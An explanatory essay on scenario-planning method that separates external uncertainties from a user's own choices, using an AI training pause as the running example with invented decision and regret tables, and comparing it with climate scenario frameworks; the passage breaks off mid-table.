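# External uncertainties and decision variables in AI scenario axes

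## External uncertainties and choices in scenario planning

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future when it is too uncertain to rely on a single forecast. Planners write a scenario set, a small group of contrasting accounts of the future meant to be used together, and ask how an organisation's plans would fare in each. The user of the set is the person or body whose decisions it should inform. The French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, adopted the method in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. Governments, companies and research groups now write scenario sets about artificial intelligence.

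Scenario planning has to deal with both external uncertainties and decision variables. An external uncertainty is an unknown that matters to the user but that the user does not control, such as the price of oil for an airline. A decision variable is something the user can choose, such as which aircraft the airline buys. Planners usually build scenarios from external uncertainties and then test choices against them, for example by asking whether a fleet would still make money if oil cost twice as much. Many AI scenario sets instead separate futures by a choice, such as whether developers pause the training of advanced systems or race ahead, and some of their readers are the people who would make that choice.

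The word "scenario" itself tends to imply a focus on the outside world. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) combined existing definitions from the literature into one, which describes scenarios as plausible narratives about the future that "reference external forces".

### How planners make the axes

A scenario axis is a variable whose different values distinguish the scenarios in a set. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes how policy teams can find axes in a workshop. Participants list the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces that drive change, then chart each driver by its importance to the policy area and the certainty of its outcome. The axes come from the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that are very important and have uncertain outcomes. The toolkit recommends acting now on important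 drivers with predictable outcomes.

The team then turns each critical uncertainty into an axis between two opposite outcomes. Productivity, for instance, runs from high and steady growth to low and fluctuating growth. Crossing two axes gives a two-by-two matrix with a different future in each corner. The Government Office for Science did this for a project on how British society might change by 2050, the target year for net zero emissions. One axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the four corners became the Slow Lane, Self-Preservation, Metropolitan and Atomised societies. The two axes have to be independent. If a change in one tends to change the other, two of the four corners describe worlds that are barely coherent.

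Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe the version of scenario planning common in business. Planners map cause and effect between drivers, group the linked drivers into clusters, and use as axes the two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty. They write four scenarios and only then stress-test the organisation's strategies, "previously kept separate and distinct", to see which hold up across the set and which depend on a single future. Wright and Goodwin also warn that settling on two clusters so early leaves out uncertainties that could have interacted to produce quite different futures.

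*The current state of scenario development* (2007) reports that the matrix became the default technique of consultants even though more than two dozen others exist. One of the others, morphological analysis, suits problems with many uncertainties. The planner gives each variable a few possible states and crosses out every pair of states that could not occur together. Six variables with three states each yield 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which is far too many to write up, but the planner has to check only 135 pairs, and each impossible pair eliminates up to 81 combinations. The planner then chooses a few of the remaining combinations that differ clearly from one another as the scenarios.

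Neither procedure includes a step for checking who controls the variable. A driver can be important, uncertain and consistent with everything else on the list, and still be something the user will decide. This mistake is easy to make inside a large organisation. The officials in the workshop may find their own minister's decisions unpredictable and so place them in the "important and uncertain" corner of the chart. The toolkit includes the question "Which changes are in our control?", but in a different exercise, in which participants describe an ideal future and the steps towards it. The same toolkit defines a stress test as a check against "possible external conditions", so it assumes that the axes are external without including a step to ensure that they are.

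Chantell Ilbury and Clem Sunter provide the missing test in their 2001 book *Mind of a Fox*. According to the business school IMD, their matrix sorts factors by whether they are certain and whether they can be controlled. Planners who applied it after ranking uncertainties by importance would keep only the important ones outside the user's control as candidate axes, and move those the user controls to the list of options for testing.

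### The organisation and its two environments

The idea behind that test is older than the two-by-two matrix. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments*, Emery and Trist (1965) classified the connections that an organisation needs to understand, writing each as L with two subscripts, 1 for the organisation and 2 for its environment. L₁₁ stands for processes inside the organisation, L₁₂ and L₂₁ for exchanges in each direction between the organisation and its environment, and L₂₂ for the ways parts of the environment affect one another. Earlier systems theory had covered the internal processes and the exchanges, but little of L₂₂. In *Fifty Years On* (2026), Merrelyn Emery counts the attention to L₂₂ among the paper's main contributions to strategic planning.

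Emery and Trist illustrated the importance of external changes with the case of a British canning company. The company held about 65 percent of the market for one canned vegetable, and it persuaded its parent group to spend several million pounds on an automated factory that could only do long runs of that product. While the factory was being built, the last post-war controls on steel strip and tin ended, and cans became cheap enough for small firms to start canning imported fruit. To keep their machines working in winter, these firms bought large amounts of the vegetable cheaply from the new quick-freezing industry, which had rejected it although it was still good for canning. Supermarkets, meanwhile, wanted goods under their own names. Within three years the small canners had more than half the market.

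The company chose none of this and could have prevented very little of it, but whether to build the factory was entirely its own decision. If the scenarios had used the factory as an axis, with the factory built in one and abandoned in the other, they would have given the board two accounts of its own plan. The board had no scenario in which people stopped buying the factory's only product, one brand of one vegetable, so it could not test the plan against that possibility.

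Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, turned the distinction into a map for scenario work, as did Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson later in what they call the Oxford approach. The organisation, which makes choices, is at the centre. The transactional environment surrounds it and consists of the customers, suppliers, competitors and regulators it deals with and can influence. The contextual environment lies further out, where the organisation has no influence. Scenarios describe how the contextual environment might change and how that would affect the transactional environment.

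Ramírez, Lang and Peterson (2021), in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, give the rule as mock advice to incompetent planners. One blunder they recommend is to confuse scenarios, "which assess what might come to pass, independent of one's will", with strategy, which "depends entirely on the choices one makes oneself". A planner who confuses the two can no longer use the scenarios to test the strategy. Another is to build scenarios from the transactional environment, so that the scenarios miss surprises from further away.

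It is harder to establish how much harm the confusion does in practice. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that accounted for the growth of commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected these futures and wrote their own, organised around destinations, which reinforced what they already believed.

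That looks like a clear case of an organisation focusing on its own plans to avoid facing the outside world, but it is one case, told by an insider, and the rejected scenarios later helped bring about industry partnerships and the post of chief technologist. The contrast is also less clear than it sounds. In the summary, the three supposedly external futures differ by the role the centre itself would take: programme manager, excellent operator, or integrator of other people's efforts. An organisation chooses its role at least partly for itself.

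### Scenarios that include the user

Some scenarios deliberately include the user's actions. Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a specific target. Each category has two types, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists as forecasts and what-if scenarios (predictive), external and strategic scenarios (explorative), and preserving and transforming scenarios (normative).

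A pause, meaning a deliberate, temporary halt to some or all training or deployment of advanced AI, could appear in any of the six scenario types. A forecast would estimate whether a large developer will halt training by a certain date, and a what-if scenario would work out what follows if one does. An external scenario would treat a pause as something that happens to the user, while a strategic scenario would trace the consequences of the user bringing one about. Normative scenarios start from a desired outcome, such as a world in which no AI system has caused a catastrophe. A preserving scenario would reach that outcome by adjusting present arrangements. A transforming scenario would assume that present arrangements prevent it, and might need a pause to allow time to replace them.

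Most of the trouble with AI scenario axes comes from confusing external scenarios with strategic ones. Both types are explorative, and they look alike on the page because each is presented as a few named stories that follow from different values of some variable. A strategic scenario answers "what could happen if we did this?" well, but it is a misleading answer to "what might we have to cope with?" because the user can choose to avoid it. Börjeson and colleagues allow several types within one study, so a set can contain both, provided that the reader can tell which is which.

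Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, traces the difference between external uncertainties and choices to the origins of scenario planning. RAND analysts considered American strategy under external uncertainties, above all what the Soviet Union would do. French planners of the same period, whose school was called *La Prospective*, wrote for the French government about the future of France. The government could influence much of what they described, and they looked for the points where pressure would change the course of events. Hughes rates how much power the users of several famous exercises had over the system in the scenarios: low for Shell in the oil market of 1972, medium for the American military in Herman Kahn's studies of nuclear escalation, and high for the French planners. A user with little power makes decisions to protect itself, while one with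 more can try to bring about the outcome it prefers.

For low-carbon scenarios, Hughes recommends an exception to the rule of Ramírez and colleagues. He would represent all the actors in the system with their motives and their power, "including the scenario user as one such system actor". The case for including the user is strongest when the user is a government and the scenarios cover its own country's energy system. Choices made in the next few years may lock in power stations and roads for decades, and a scenario that omits the government cannot show who has to act and when. Hughes makes the exception only if the scenario identifies the user and states what the user can and cannot do, because otherwise, in his view, the exercise becomes wishful thinking. He bases this advice on a review of earlier exercises and does not test whether scenario sets that include their user lead to better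 decisions.

Official guidance can treat scenarios both as descriptions of external conditions and as options to choose between. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) defines scenarios as stories about how "the external environment might develop", but it also lists selecting a preferred scenario for policy to work towards as one of their uses. That use assumes that the government can influence part of the "external" environment.

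### One variable, four users

Whether a variable is external therefore depends on the user. The table shows whether a pause in frontier training (training the most capable AI models) is external for each of four users.

| User | What it can decide | What it can influence | What it has to take as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI laboratory | Whether to halt its own training runs | Whether rivals halt too, and what its own government requires | Whether a distant government halts developers with which the laboratory has no dealings |
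| The US government | Whether to order a halt by developers under its jurisdiction | Whether those developers halt voluntarily, and whether other countries agree to match them | Whether a government that refuses to negotiate halts its own developers |
| The UK government | Whether to restrict training in Britain | Whether the United States and others order a halt | Whether companies that train their models abroad halt without being asked |
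| A hospital | Only how far it relies on AI tools that a pause might affect | Next to nothing | Whether a pause happens, who joins it and how long it lasts |

For the hospital, a pause is entirely external. It could sensibly use a pause as an axis and ask whether its plans for AI-assisted diagnosis would survive two years without better models. For the laboratory, "pause" covers several variables, and separating them removes much of the confusion. Whether the laboratory itself halts belongs on its list of options. The laboratory can also influence whether its rivals halt, although for a small laboratory with no standing among its competitors, that may be close to external.

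The American row is complicated because "the US government" is not a single decision-maker. A law needs Congress and normally the president's signature, and an official who writes scenarios for one department can only hope to influence either. The more precisely a scenario set names its user, the easier it is to separate external uncertainties from choices. Actors who can do little separately may also hold a decision jointly, as Hughes observes of the people who wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios for South Africa. For example, no single laboratory or government can choose a worldwide pause, but the main ones together could.

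The third column of the table is the awkward one. Shell's planners concluded in 1972 that a cut in oil supply was virtually certain unless the importing countries acted together to reduce their consumption. Shell thought it might influence those countries' policy and lobbied their governments, but when the lobbying failed it had to plan as if the policy were external. The British net zero scenarios, which were used by the government, contain a milder example. One component of their trust axis runs from declining to resurgent trust in government and its communications. Ministers cannot decide that people will trust them, though their conduct has some effect on it.

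Very large users also influence more of their surroundings than the map of zones suggests. Emery and Trist describe "turbulent fields", in which some organisations are so big that their actions set off processes in the environment itself, like soldiers marching in step across a bridge. A leading AI laboratory that speeds up or slows down may change how fast its rivals move, what investors fund and what legislators fear, which would leave little of its surroundings wholly independent of its choices.

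Planners can handle the middle category without banning it. Wright and Goodwin describe an optional step after the four stories are written, in which the team asks how each competitor, regulator, customer and supplier would respond as a given story unfolds. This includes the parties the user can influence as actors in the scenarios, so the axes can stay outside the user's influence. A planner who wants to use an influenced variable as an axis can ask how it would change if the user did nothing new, and treat the effect of any new effort as part of the option being tested. For the net zero set, this would mean varying trust for reasons other than the policy being tested, then asking whether that policy would raise or lower it. The separation is never perfect, and it requires judging how much influence the user really has, which organisations tend to do poorly.

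Whether an axis is an external uncertainty or a choice depends on who is using the scenarios, so the sorting has to start with a user. Ramírez and colleagues put the failure to name one first on their list of blunders, and they say that a generic set for "anyone" is relevant to no one until somebody reworks it. That criticism applies to sets that claim to guide decisions, but it is harsh on scenarios written to start a public argument, which can succeed without serving any particular organisation's plans. Börjeson and colleagues count people as users even if they never asked for the scenario directed at them, so a public report on the future of AI may have a senator, a laboratory's chief executive and a hospital manager among its users. The same pause axis is at least partly a choice for the senator and the chief executive, but an external uncertainty for the hospital manager.

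Some scenario sets avoid the problem by naming their audience. In 2026, the British government set out five AI scenarios that should help policymakers, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026). If a set names no audience, each reader has to work out which axes are external uncertainties and which are their own decisions. A reader who controls one axis of a four-scenario matrix may find that it contains only two futures that could happen to them, each described twice, once for each option they could choose.

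## What is lost when a pause becomes an axis: a worked example

A matrix in which the reader controls one axis is a kind of decision table. One side lists what the reader could do, and the other lists what might be true whatever the reader does. Setting out a pause in such a table shows exactly what a scenario set loses when it leaves out some of the cells or treats the reader's own pause as an external uncertainty.

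### Acts, states and levers

The standard layout for a decision problem comes from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* lists its parts as states of the world, consequences and acts. Exactly one state is true, and the person deciding does not know which. Consequences are what that person cares about, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. For an airline, each possible purchase of aircraft is an act, each possible oil price is a state, and only the states have probabilities.

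*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, made the same separation for public policy. It sorted everything relevant to a decision into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. The last column of the table applies this scheme to a pause.

| Letter | Meaning | In the RAND study | For a government considering a pause |
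|---|---|---|---|
| X | Exogenous (external) uncertainties, outside the decision-makers' control | Economic growth rates, the resilience of the environment | How hard it is to make advanced AI safe |
| L | Policy levers, the near-term actions that make up a strategy | A pollution tax, limits on the growth of emissions | Whether to halt training, when and for how long |
| R | Relationships, which link levers and uncertainties to results | The equations of a computer model | How a halt affects safety research and the economy |
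| M | Measures, by which people rank the results | Income, length of life and environmental quality, with various weights | Lives, income and national security, with various weights |

One entry under X in the RAND study is "future decisionmakers", including their values and capabilities. People acting today cannot control what their successors will know or want. By the same reasoning, a government can choose to order a five-year pause, but it has to treat the next government's decision to keep or lift the pause as an external uncertainty.

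### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues designed XLRM to provide inputs for robust decision making, a procedure meant for deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the procedure's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

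The analysts and the people who have a stake in the decision first fill in the four categories. A computer then combines different values of the uncertainties into hundreds to millions of possible futures and runs every candidate strategy through them. The analysts prefer to include some futures that may be impossible, because leaving out an important one does more damage.

Next they calculate regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there:

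Regret of a strategy in a future = best performance of any strategy in that future − performance of this strategy in that future

They repeat the calculation for each measure of success that the parties care about. A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of futures and measures. Once a strategy looks robust, the computer searches for futures in which that strategy fails. People then judge whether those futures are serious enough to justify changing the strategy, and any revised version goes through the same tests.

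The RAND team first tried fixed strategies, ranging from staying the course to a crash effort to make growth less polluting, and found none of them robust. They then tried milestones, which limit how fast emissions may grow. A strict milestone called No Increase did badly in some futures, so the team added a "safety valve" that allowed later decision-makers to relax it. The version with the safety valve also had a worst case, but it was more robust. Lempert and colleagues say they considered too few levers to support real policy recommendations.

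Lempert and colleagues use "scenario" to mean one future combined with one strategy, which can mislead readers who come from scenario planning. Their scenarios therefore include the user's policy, but this does no harm because the computer can run the other strategies in the same future. A published set of two or four stories is usually too small to show the other strategies in each future.

Work on AI policy in 2025 and 2026 seems to have borrowed the reasoning more than the computation. The LessWrong post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software that would let think tanks test their plans against tens of thousands of futures, and its author knew of no one doing this for AI governance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making and proposes a public registry to apply it. An authority would keep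 a library of crisis scenarios, and laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. Like XLRM, this separates the crisis from the response, but Mengesha designs an institution and does not analyze any policy.

Two RAND papers also separate external uncertainties from decision variables. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) varies the cost of AI risk across four scenarios and lists the policy options separately. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster however artificial general intelligence develops.

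*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to a computed stress test of a pause. It models AI competition during takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, which lasts either 18 or 36 months at full speed. If the leader pauses alone, it can wait at most 12.0 months in the shorter takeoff and 11.9 in the longer before the follower overtakes it. Much of this apparent robustness comes from the set-up, because the paper adjusts the follower in both cases to start six months behind and to need 12 months to catch up.

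### A government decides whether to pause

A small invented example shows what the separation does. A government must choose whether to pause the training of advanced AI or let it continue. It does not know whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) will be easy or hard. The values run from 0 (the worst outcome) to 100 (the best).

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
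|---|---|---|
| Pause | 70 | 60 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 |

If alignment is easy, a pause only delays the benefits of AI. If it is hard, continuing development leads to disaster, while a pause gives researchers time to prepare.

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected value of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Pause: 70(1 − p) + 60p = 70 − 10p

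Continue: 100(1 − p) + 0p = 100 − 100p

Pausing has the higher expected value when p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.4, pausing is worth 66 and continuing 60. At p = 0.2, pausing is worth 68 and continuing 80. Two ministers could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about the pause because one expects alignment to be harder.

The regret table comes from subtracting each value from the best one in its column.

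| | Regret if alignment is easy | Regret if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Continue | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A government that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would pause, and it would not need to estimate p. Lempert and colleagues report that Savage offered this rule for people who are vague about their probabilities, and that one of its defects is that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. If the chance of "hard" were only 5 percent, continuing would be worth 95 and pausing 69.5, but a government following the rule would still pause. Analysts who use robust decision making therefore look at regret across the whole range of futures and leave people to judge which bad cases matter.

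The max-min rule is even more cautious and compares only the worst outcome of each option. It favours pausing, whose worst outcome is 60, over continuing, whose worst outcome is 0, and would still do so if continuing were worth 1,000 when alignment is easy. In that case the regret from pausing would be 930, so the regret rule would favour continuing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

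The results of all these rules also depend on the values. If the government could recover from a hard case, so that continuing was worth 40 there instead of 0, its largest regret from continuing would fall to 20. The regret rule would then favour continuing, and the expected values would favour a pause only if p was above 0.6.

### Scenario sets with missing cells

A writer with room for only two stories has to leave out half the table. If both stories come from the "hard" column, the government continues and disaster follows in one, and it pauses and avoids the disaster in the other. The reader compares 0 with 60, and pausing looks right however likely it is that alignment is easy, because neither story shows that case. If both stories come from the "easy" column, the reader compares 100 with 70, and pausing looks like a waste even if alignment is almost certainly hard.

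Each story in such a pair may be plausible and well researched. The bias comes from the selection, so checking the stories one at a time will not reveal it.

A scenario set can also change the choice and the state together. Suppose the government continues and alignment turns out hard in one story, while in the other it pauses and alignment turns out easy. The values are 0 and 70. The difference reflects both changes, but a reader will probably credit all of it to the pause. The size of each effect depends on which change is counted first. If the pause is counted first, going through "pause, hard", it adds 60 and the easier problem adds 10. If the easier problem is counted first, going through "continue, easy", it adds 100 and the pause takes away 30. A reader who sees only the two stories cannot tell whether pausing helped.

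Printing all four cells removes the bias, but the set then covers only one external uncertainty. If the planner used both axes for external uncertainties, such as the difficulty of alignment and the speed of AI progress, the four stories would describe four different situations the government might face. The government could then test pausing and continuing in each, which gives eight combinations from only four stories.

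### Testing a policy inside its own scenario

Suppose officials receive a scenario called "The Pause", in which their government has halted AI training and the halt has worked. They cannot use it to find out whether to pause, because the scenario assumes they already have, and they cannot test continuing without contradicting it. A stress test holds external conditions fixed while the policy changes, but this scenario ties those conditions to a single policy.

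*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, defends writing the policy into the scenario. It argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world, and that the attempt exposes their weak points. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, because anyone who writes a story about a pause has to decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when a company refuses to stop.

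But whoever writes the story also chooses how hard alignment is and how quickly AI advances, and can unintentionally choose conditions that suit the policy. The story may show that a pause could work, but not whether pausing would be better than continuing under the same conditions. To compare the two, the AI Futures Project or anyone else using the method would need a second version with the same external conditions and no pause.

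Keeping the policy out of the scenarios also makes the policy easier to improve. In the invented example, the test shows that pausing gives up 30 if alignment is easy and continuing loses everything if it is hard. That suggests a third option, which is to continue while preparing to stop, and to stop if safety tests start to go badly. If this option is worth 90 when alignment is easy and 45 when it is hard, because the warning may come late, its largest regret is 15, half that of pausing. At p = 0.4 its expected value is 72, against 66 for pausing and 60 for continuing, and it is the best of the three for any p between about 0.18 and 0.57.

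This is the kind of adaptive strategy that Lempert and colleagues look for, with a signpost to watch for and an action to take when it appears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends regulation that responds quickly to changing conditions. A scenario set whose axis runs from "pause" to "no pause" has no obvious place for such a strategy, because the strategy could lead to either one depending on what the tests show.

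### A probability for the government's own pause

A forecaster might try to deal with the choice by giving it a probability like everything else. Suppose that the government's analysts put the chance of its own pause at 30 percent and the chance that alignment is hard at 40 percent. The average value is:

0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 60 = 61.8

The average of 61.8 does not help the government choose, because it is not the expected value of either option. Pausing has an expected value of 66, and continuing has an expected value of 60. If the analysts raised the chance of a pause to 50 percent, the average would rise to 63, although nothing about either option would have changed.

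The same calculation can hide what a minister most needs to know, which is how the government's choice changes the risk. In the example, disaster happens only if the government continues and alignment is hard, so its probability is 40 percent if the government continues and zero if it pauses. Multiplying the 40 percent by a 0.7 probability that the government continues gives 28 percent. A minister who reads "28 percent chance of disaster" may take it as a fact about the world, when it depends on a guess about what she and her colleagues will do.

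A bank that lends to chip makers could reasonably use the 30 percent probability, since the government's decision is external to the bank. The government could not, because the decision is its own, and this holds even if people can assign probabilities to their own acts, which philosophers dispute.

### When a pause changes the odds

The example assumes that the government's choice has no effect on which column turns out to be true. Real choices do have an effect, and a pause is often meant to change the odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long halt because alignment is probably difficult and a halt would give people time to be careful. It also asks world leaders to weigh how likely various risks and benefits are under different lengths of pause, which makes little sense if the probabilities are the same for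 every length.

How serious the objection is depends on what "hard" means. If it describes the problem itself, a pause cannot change it, any more than extra time makes a theorem easier. The extra time helps researchers prepare, and the 60 for "pause, hard" already includes that benefit. Lowering the probability of "hard" as well would count the benefit twice.

The columns could instead describe whether researchers have solved alignment by the time developers train the dangerous systems. A pause does change the probability that they have. With these columns, the values in the table also have to change, because training such systems without a solution would be disastrous whether or not there had been a pause.

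| | Solved in time | Not solved in time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 70 | 0 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 |

Pausing makes the first column more likely, but comparing the options column by column leaves this out. In that comparison, continuing does better than pausing in the first column and equally well in the second, so it has no regret in either. Now suppose that the chance of failure is 40 percent if the government continues and 10 percent if it pauses. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, and pausing is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63.

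Using a separate probability for each option therefore corrects the expected values. It also shows that supporters and opponents of the pause need to argue about how much it would reduce the chance of failure. With these values, pausing is better only if it cuts that chance from 40 percent to less than 1/7, or about 14 percent, so halving it would not be enough.

The regret table still doesn't work, because regret compares options within a column, and here the choice helps determine the column. The fix is to describe each state in enough detail to include what would happen under either choice. If a pause never prevents a solution, the same probabilities fit the following table.

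| | Solved either way | Solved only with a pause | Not solved either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Pause | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The government's choice no longer affects which column is true. The expected values are still 63 and 60, but the largest regret is now 30 for pausing and 70 for continuing. The biographical entry *Savage, Leonard James* describes a later version of the theory, by the philosopher James Joyce, in which an option's expected utility is the same however the analyst divides up the states. Dividing the states differently here left the expected values unchanged but reversed which option has the smaller maximum regret.

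The detailed table also makes it easier to notice that the analysts left out a fourth state, in which alignment is solved only if the government continues. This could happen because safety researchers might need to study more advanced models to find out how they fail. In this state, pausing would be worth 0 and continuing 100. If a little over four percentage points of probability moved to it from "solved either way", pausing would lose its whole advantage in expected value. The regret rule would favour continuing as soon as the analysts accepted the state as possible, because pausing would then have a possible regret of 100.

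Conditional probabilities help only if someone can estimate them, and how much a month of pausing improves safety is very uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this by assuming that danger falls exponentially during a pause as research adds protection. To be acceptable, a pause has to begin before the danger passes a set ceiling, last long enough to keep later development below that ceiling, and end before the developer loses its lead. In one case, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research to meet the ceiling, while the lead allows only 12. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of how fast safety research works. The length of the lead also depends on how rivals choose to respond to the pause.

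## Climate scenarios and South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios: two ways to handle policy

Climate policy raises the same problem as an AI pause. Emissions depend on both how societies develop and what governments do to limit them. Climate researchers have long tried to separate the two. By contrast, a group of politicians, business people and academics in South Africa built four scenarios in 1991 and 1992 almost entirely from political choices.

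### Emissions without new climate policy

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The scenarios are based on four storylines about population, economic growth, technology and the environment, which modelling teams turned into numbers using six computer models. The report's terms of reference ruled out additional climate initiatives, so no scenario could assume that governments would carry out the UN climate convention or meet the emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol.

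This rule produced a policy-free baseline, a scenario that leaves out new action by its user so the user can test that action against it. A government could add a carbon tax to one of the scenarios, run the model again and measure the tax's effect by the drop in emissions. The IPCC gave the scenarios no probabilities and warned against treating them as policy recommendations.

### Pathways, forcing levels and policy assumptions

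Climate researchers' next framework brought climate policy back as a separate component. *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) sets out a matrix with two axes. One consists of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), alternative accounts of how societies, economies and technology could develop. The other is the level of radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap in the climate system, so more forcing means more warming.

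Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues put explicit policies for cutting emissions or adapting to warming into what they call shared policy assumptions. In *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (2014), a companion paper with the same main title, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues argue that these assumptions can make scenarios easier to compare. Without them, two teams could study the same cell and get different costs only because one assumed a worldwide carbon price and the other assumed rules that varied by country.

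The two axes are not a pair of external uncertainties. In RAND's XLRM scheme, the pathway belongs under X and the policy assumptions under L, while the forcing level results from both:

Forcing level = result of (socioeconomic pathway, climate policy)

A coastal city can treat the forcing level as external, since nothing it does will noticeably change global warming. For the large emitters acting together, the same level is a target, and they can use the matrix to examine what reaching it would take in different kinds of world.

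One cell pairs SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway, with warming that is likely to stay below 2 °C. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) provide suitable rules for this cell in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, their design for the newest scenarios, which climate-modelling centres around the world will run and compare. In their Low scenario, the chance of staying below 2 °C is always more than 66 percent. Emissions in 2030 roughly match countries' pledges, and net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero around 2070. Carbon prices start higher in rich countries and become the same everywhere by 2070.

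An analyst would start with SSP2's population, incomes and technology, then derive an emissions path from the 2 °C limit. The policy assumption is the rule about who pays how much for carbon. Within that rule, the model adjusts carbon prices until emissions follow the path, then calculates what the policy costs and which countries pay. The prices below, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, are invented.

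| | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 120 | 210 | 300 |
| Poorer countries, if prices become equal by 2070 | 40 | 170 | 300 |
| Poorer countries, if prices become equal by 2050 | 40 | 210 | 300 |

Van Vuuren and colleagues suggest the earlier date for a more ambitious scenario, Very Low. Using that date in this cell would make poorer countries cut more by 2050. Total emissions would then fall below the required path, so the model could lower prices slightly everywhere. The analyst could then compare the two rules on cost and fairness. Both would have the same pathway and limit on warming, so any difference would come from the policy.

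To find out how much the pathway matters, the analyst would replace SSP2 with SSP3, a pathway of nationalism and regional conflict, and keep the limit and the price rule the same. Some cells may stay empty because, for each of them, no believable policy leads from its pathway to its level of warming.

### Policy inside the baseline

The IPCC's 2000 scenarios only partly separate policy from external uncertainties. The IPCC acknowledged that policies with aims other than limiting climate change affect emissions, and that governments influence population, technology and pollution control, so the storylines include that influence. One of them, B1, describes a world that already values environmental protection, where greenhouse gas concentrations can stabilise without new climate policy. A carbon tax would appear to have little effect if tested against B1, because people in that world have already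 made many of the changes the tax is meant to bring about.

The newer pathways have the same difficulty. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe SSP5 as having strong international institutions, which could support rapid cuts in emissions once governments wanted them. In their SSP3 scenario, countries concentrate on security and put up trade barriers, and climate policy collapses. If the government of a large economy treats SSP3 as an external condition, it also treats some of its own trade and security policy as external.

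Removing government from the pathways entirely would be hard, because schools, trade and energy research all affect emissions. To test a climate policy, the baseline only has to leave out that policy. But the same pathway is a poor baseline for judging other policies it already includes, such as a trade agreement.

The no-policy baseline also became less realistic as governments adopted climate policies. A carbon tax that was only proposed in 2000 could be in force by 2025, and a scenario without it would then be out of date. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept a similar loss of realism in the new scenarios by asking modelling teams to leave out the damage that climate change does to farming, economic growth and ecosystems. Other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore call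 the scenarios plausible only on the assumption that warming does no harm, which matters most for the hottest ones.

### The dispute over the highest pathway

An omission that makes a scenario useful for a test can make it misleading as a forecast, as the dispute over SSP5-8.5 shows. SSP5-8.5 had the highest emissions in the previous set of pathways, and its name combines the pathway SSP5 with a forcing level of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite criticism going back to 2017 of the plausibility of both SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5.

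They now agree that such high emissions have become implausible, citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. So the scenario became implausible partly because governments adopted the kind of policies that a no-policy baseline leaves out. A researcher studying what past policy has achieved could still use such a scenario, but a coastal engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall has much more reason to object to it.

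The 2026 design has seven scenarios, and four of them show how the treatment of policy changed.

| Scenario | What governments do about the climate | Main pathway |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weaken or abandon existing policies | SSP3 |
| High-to-Low | Do little until the second half of the century, then cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2100 | SSP5 |
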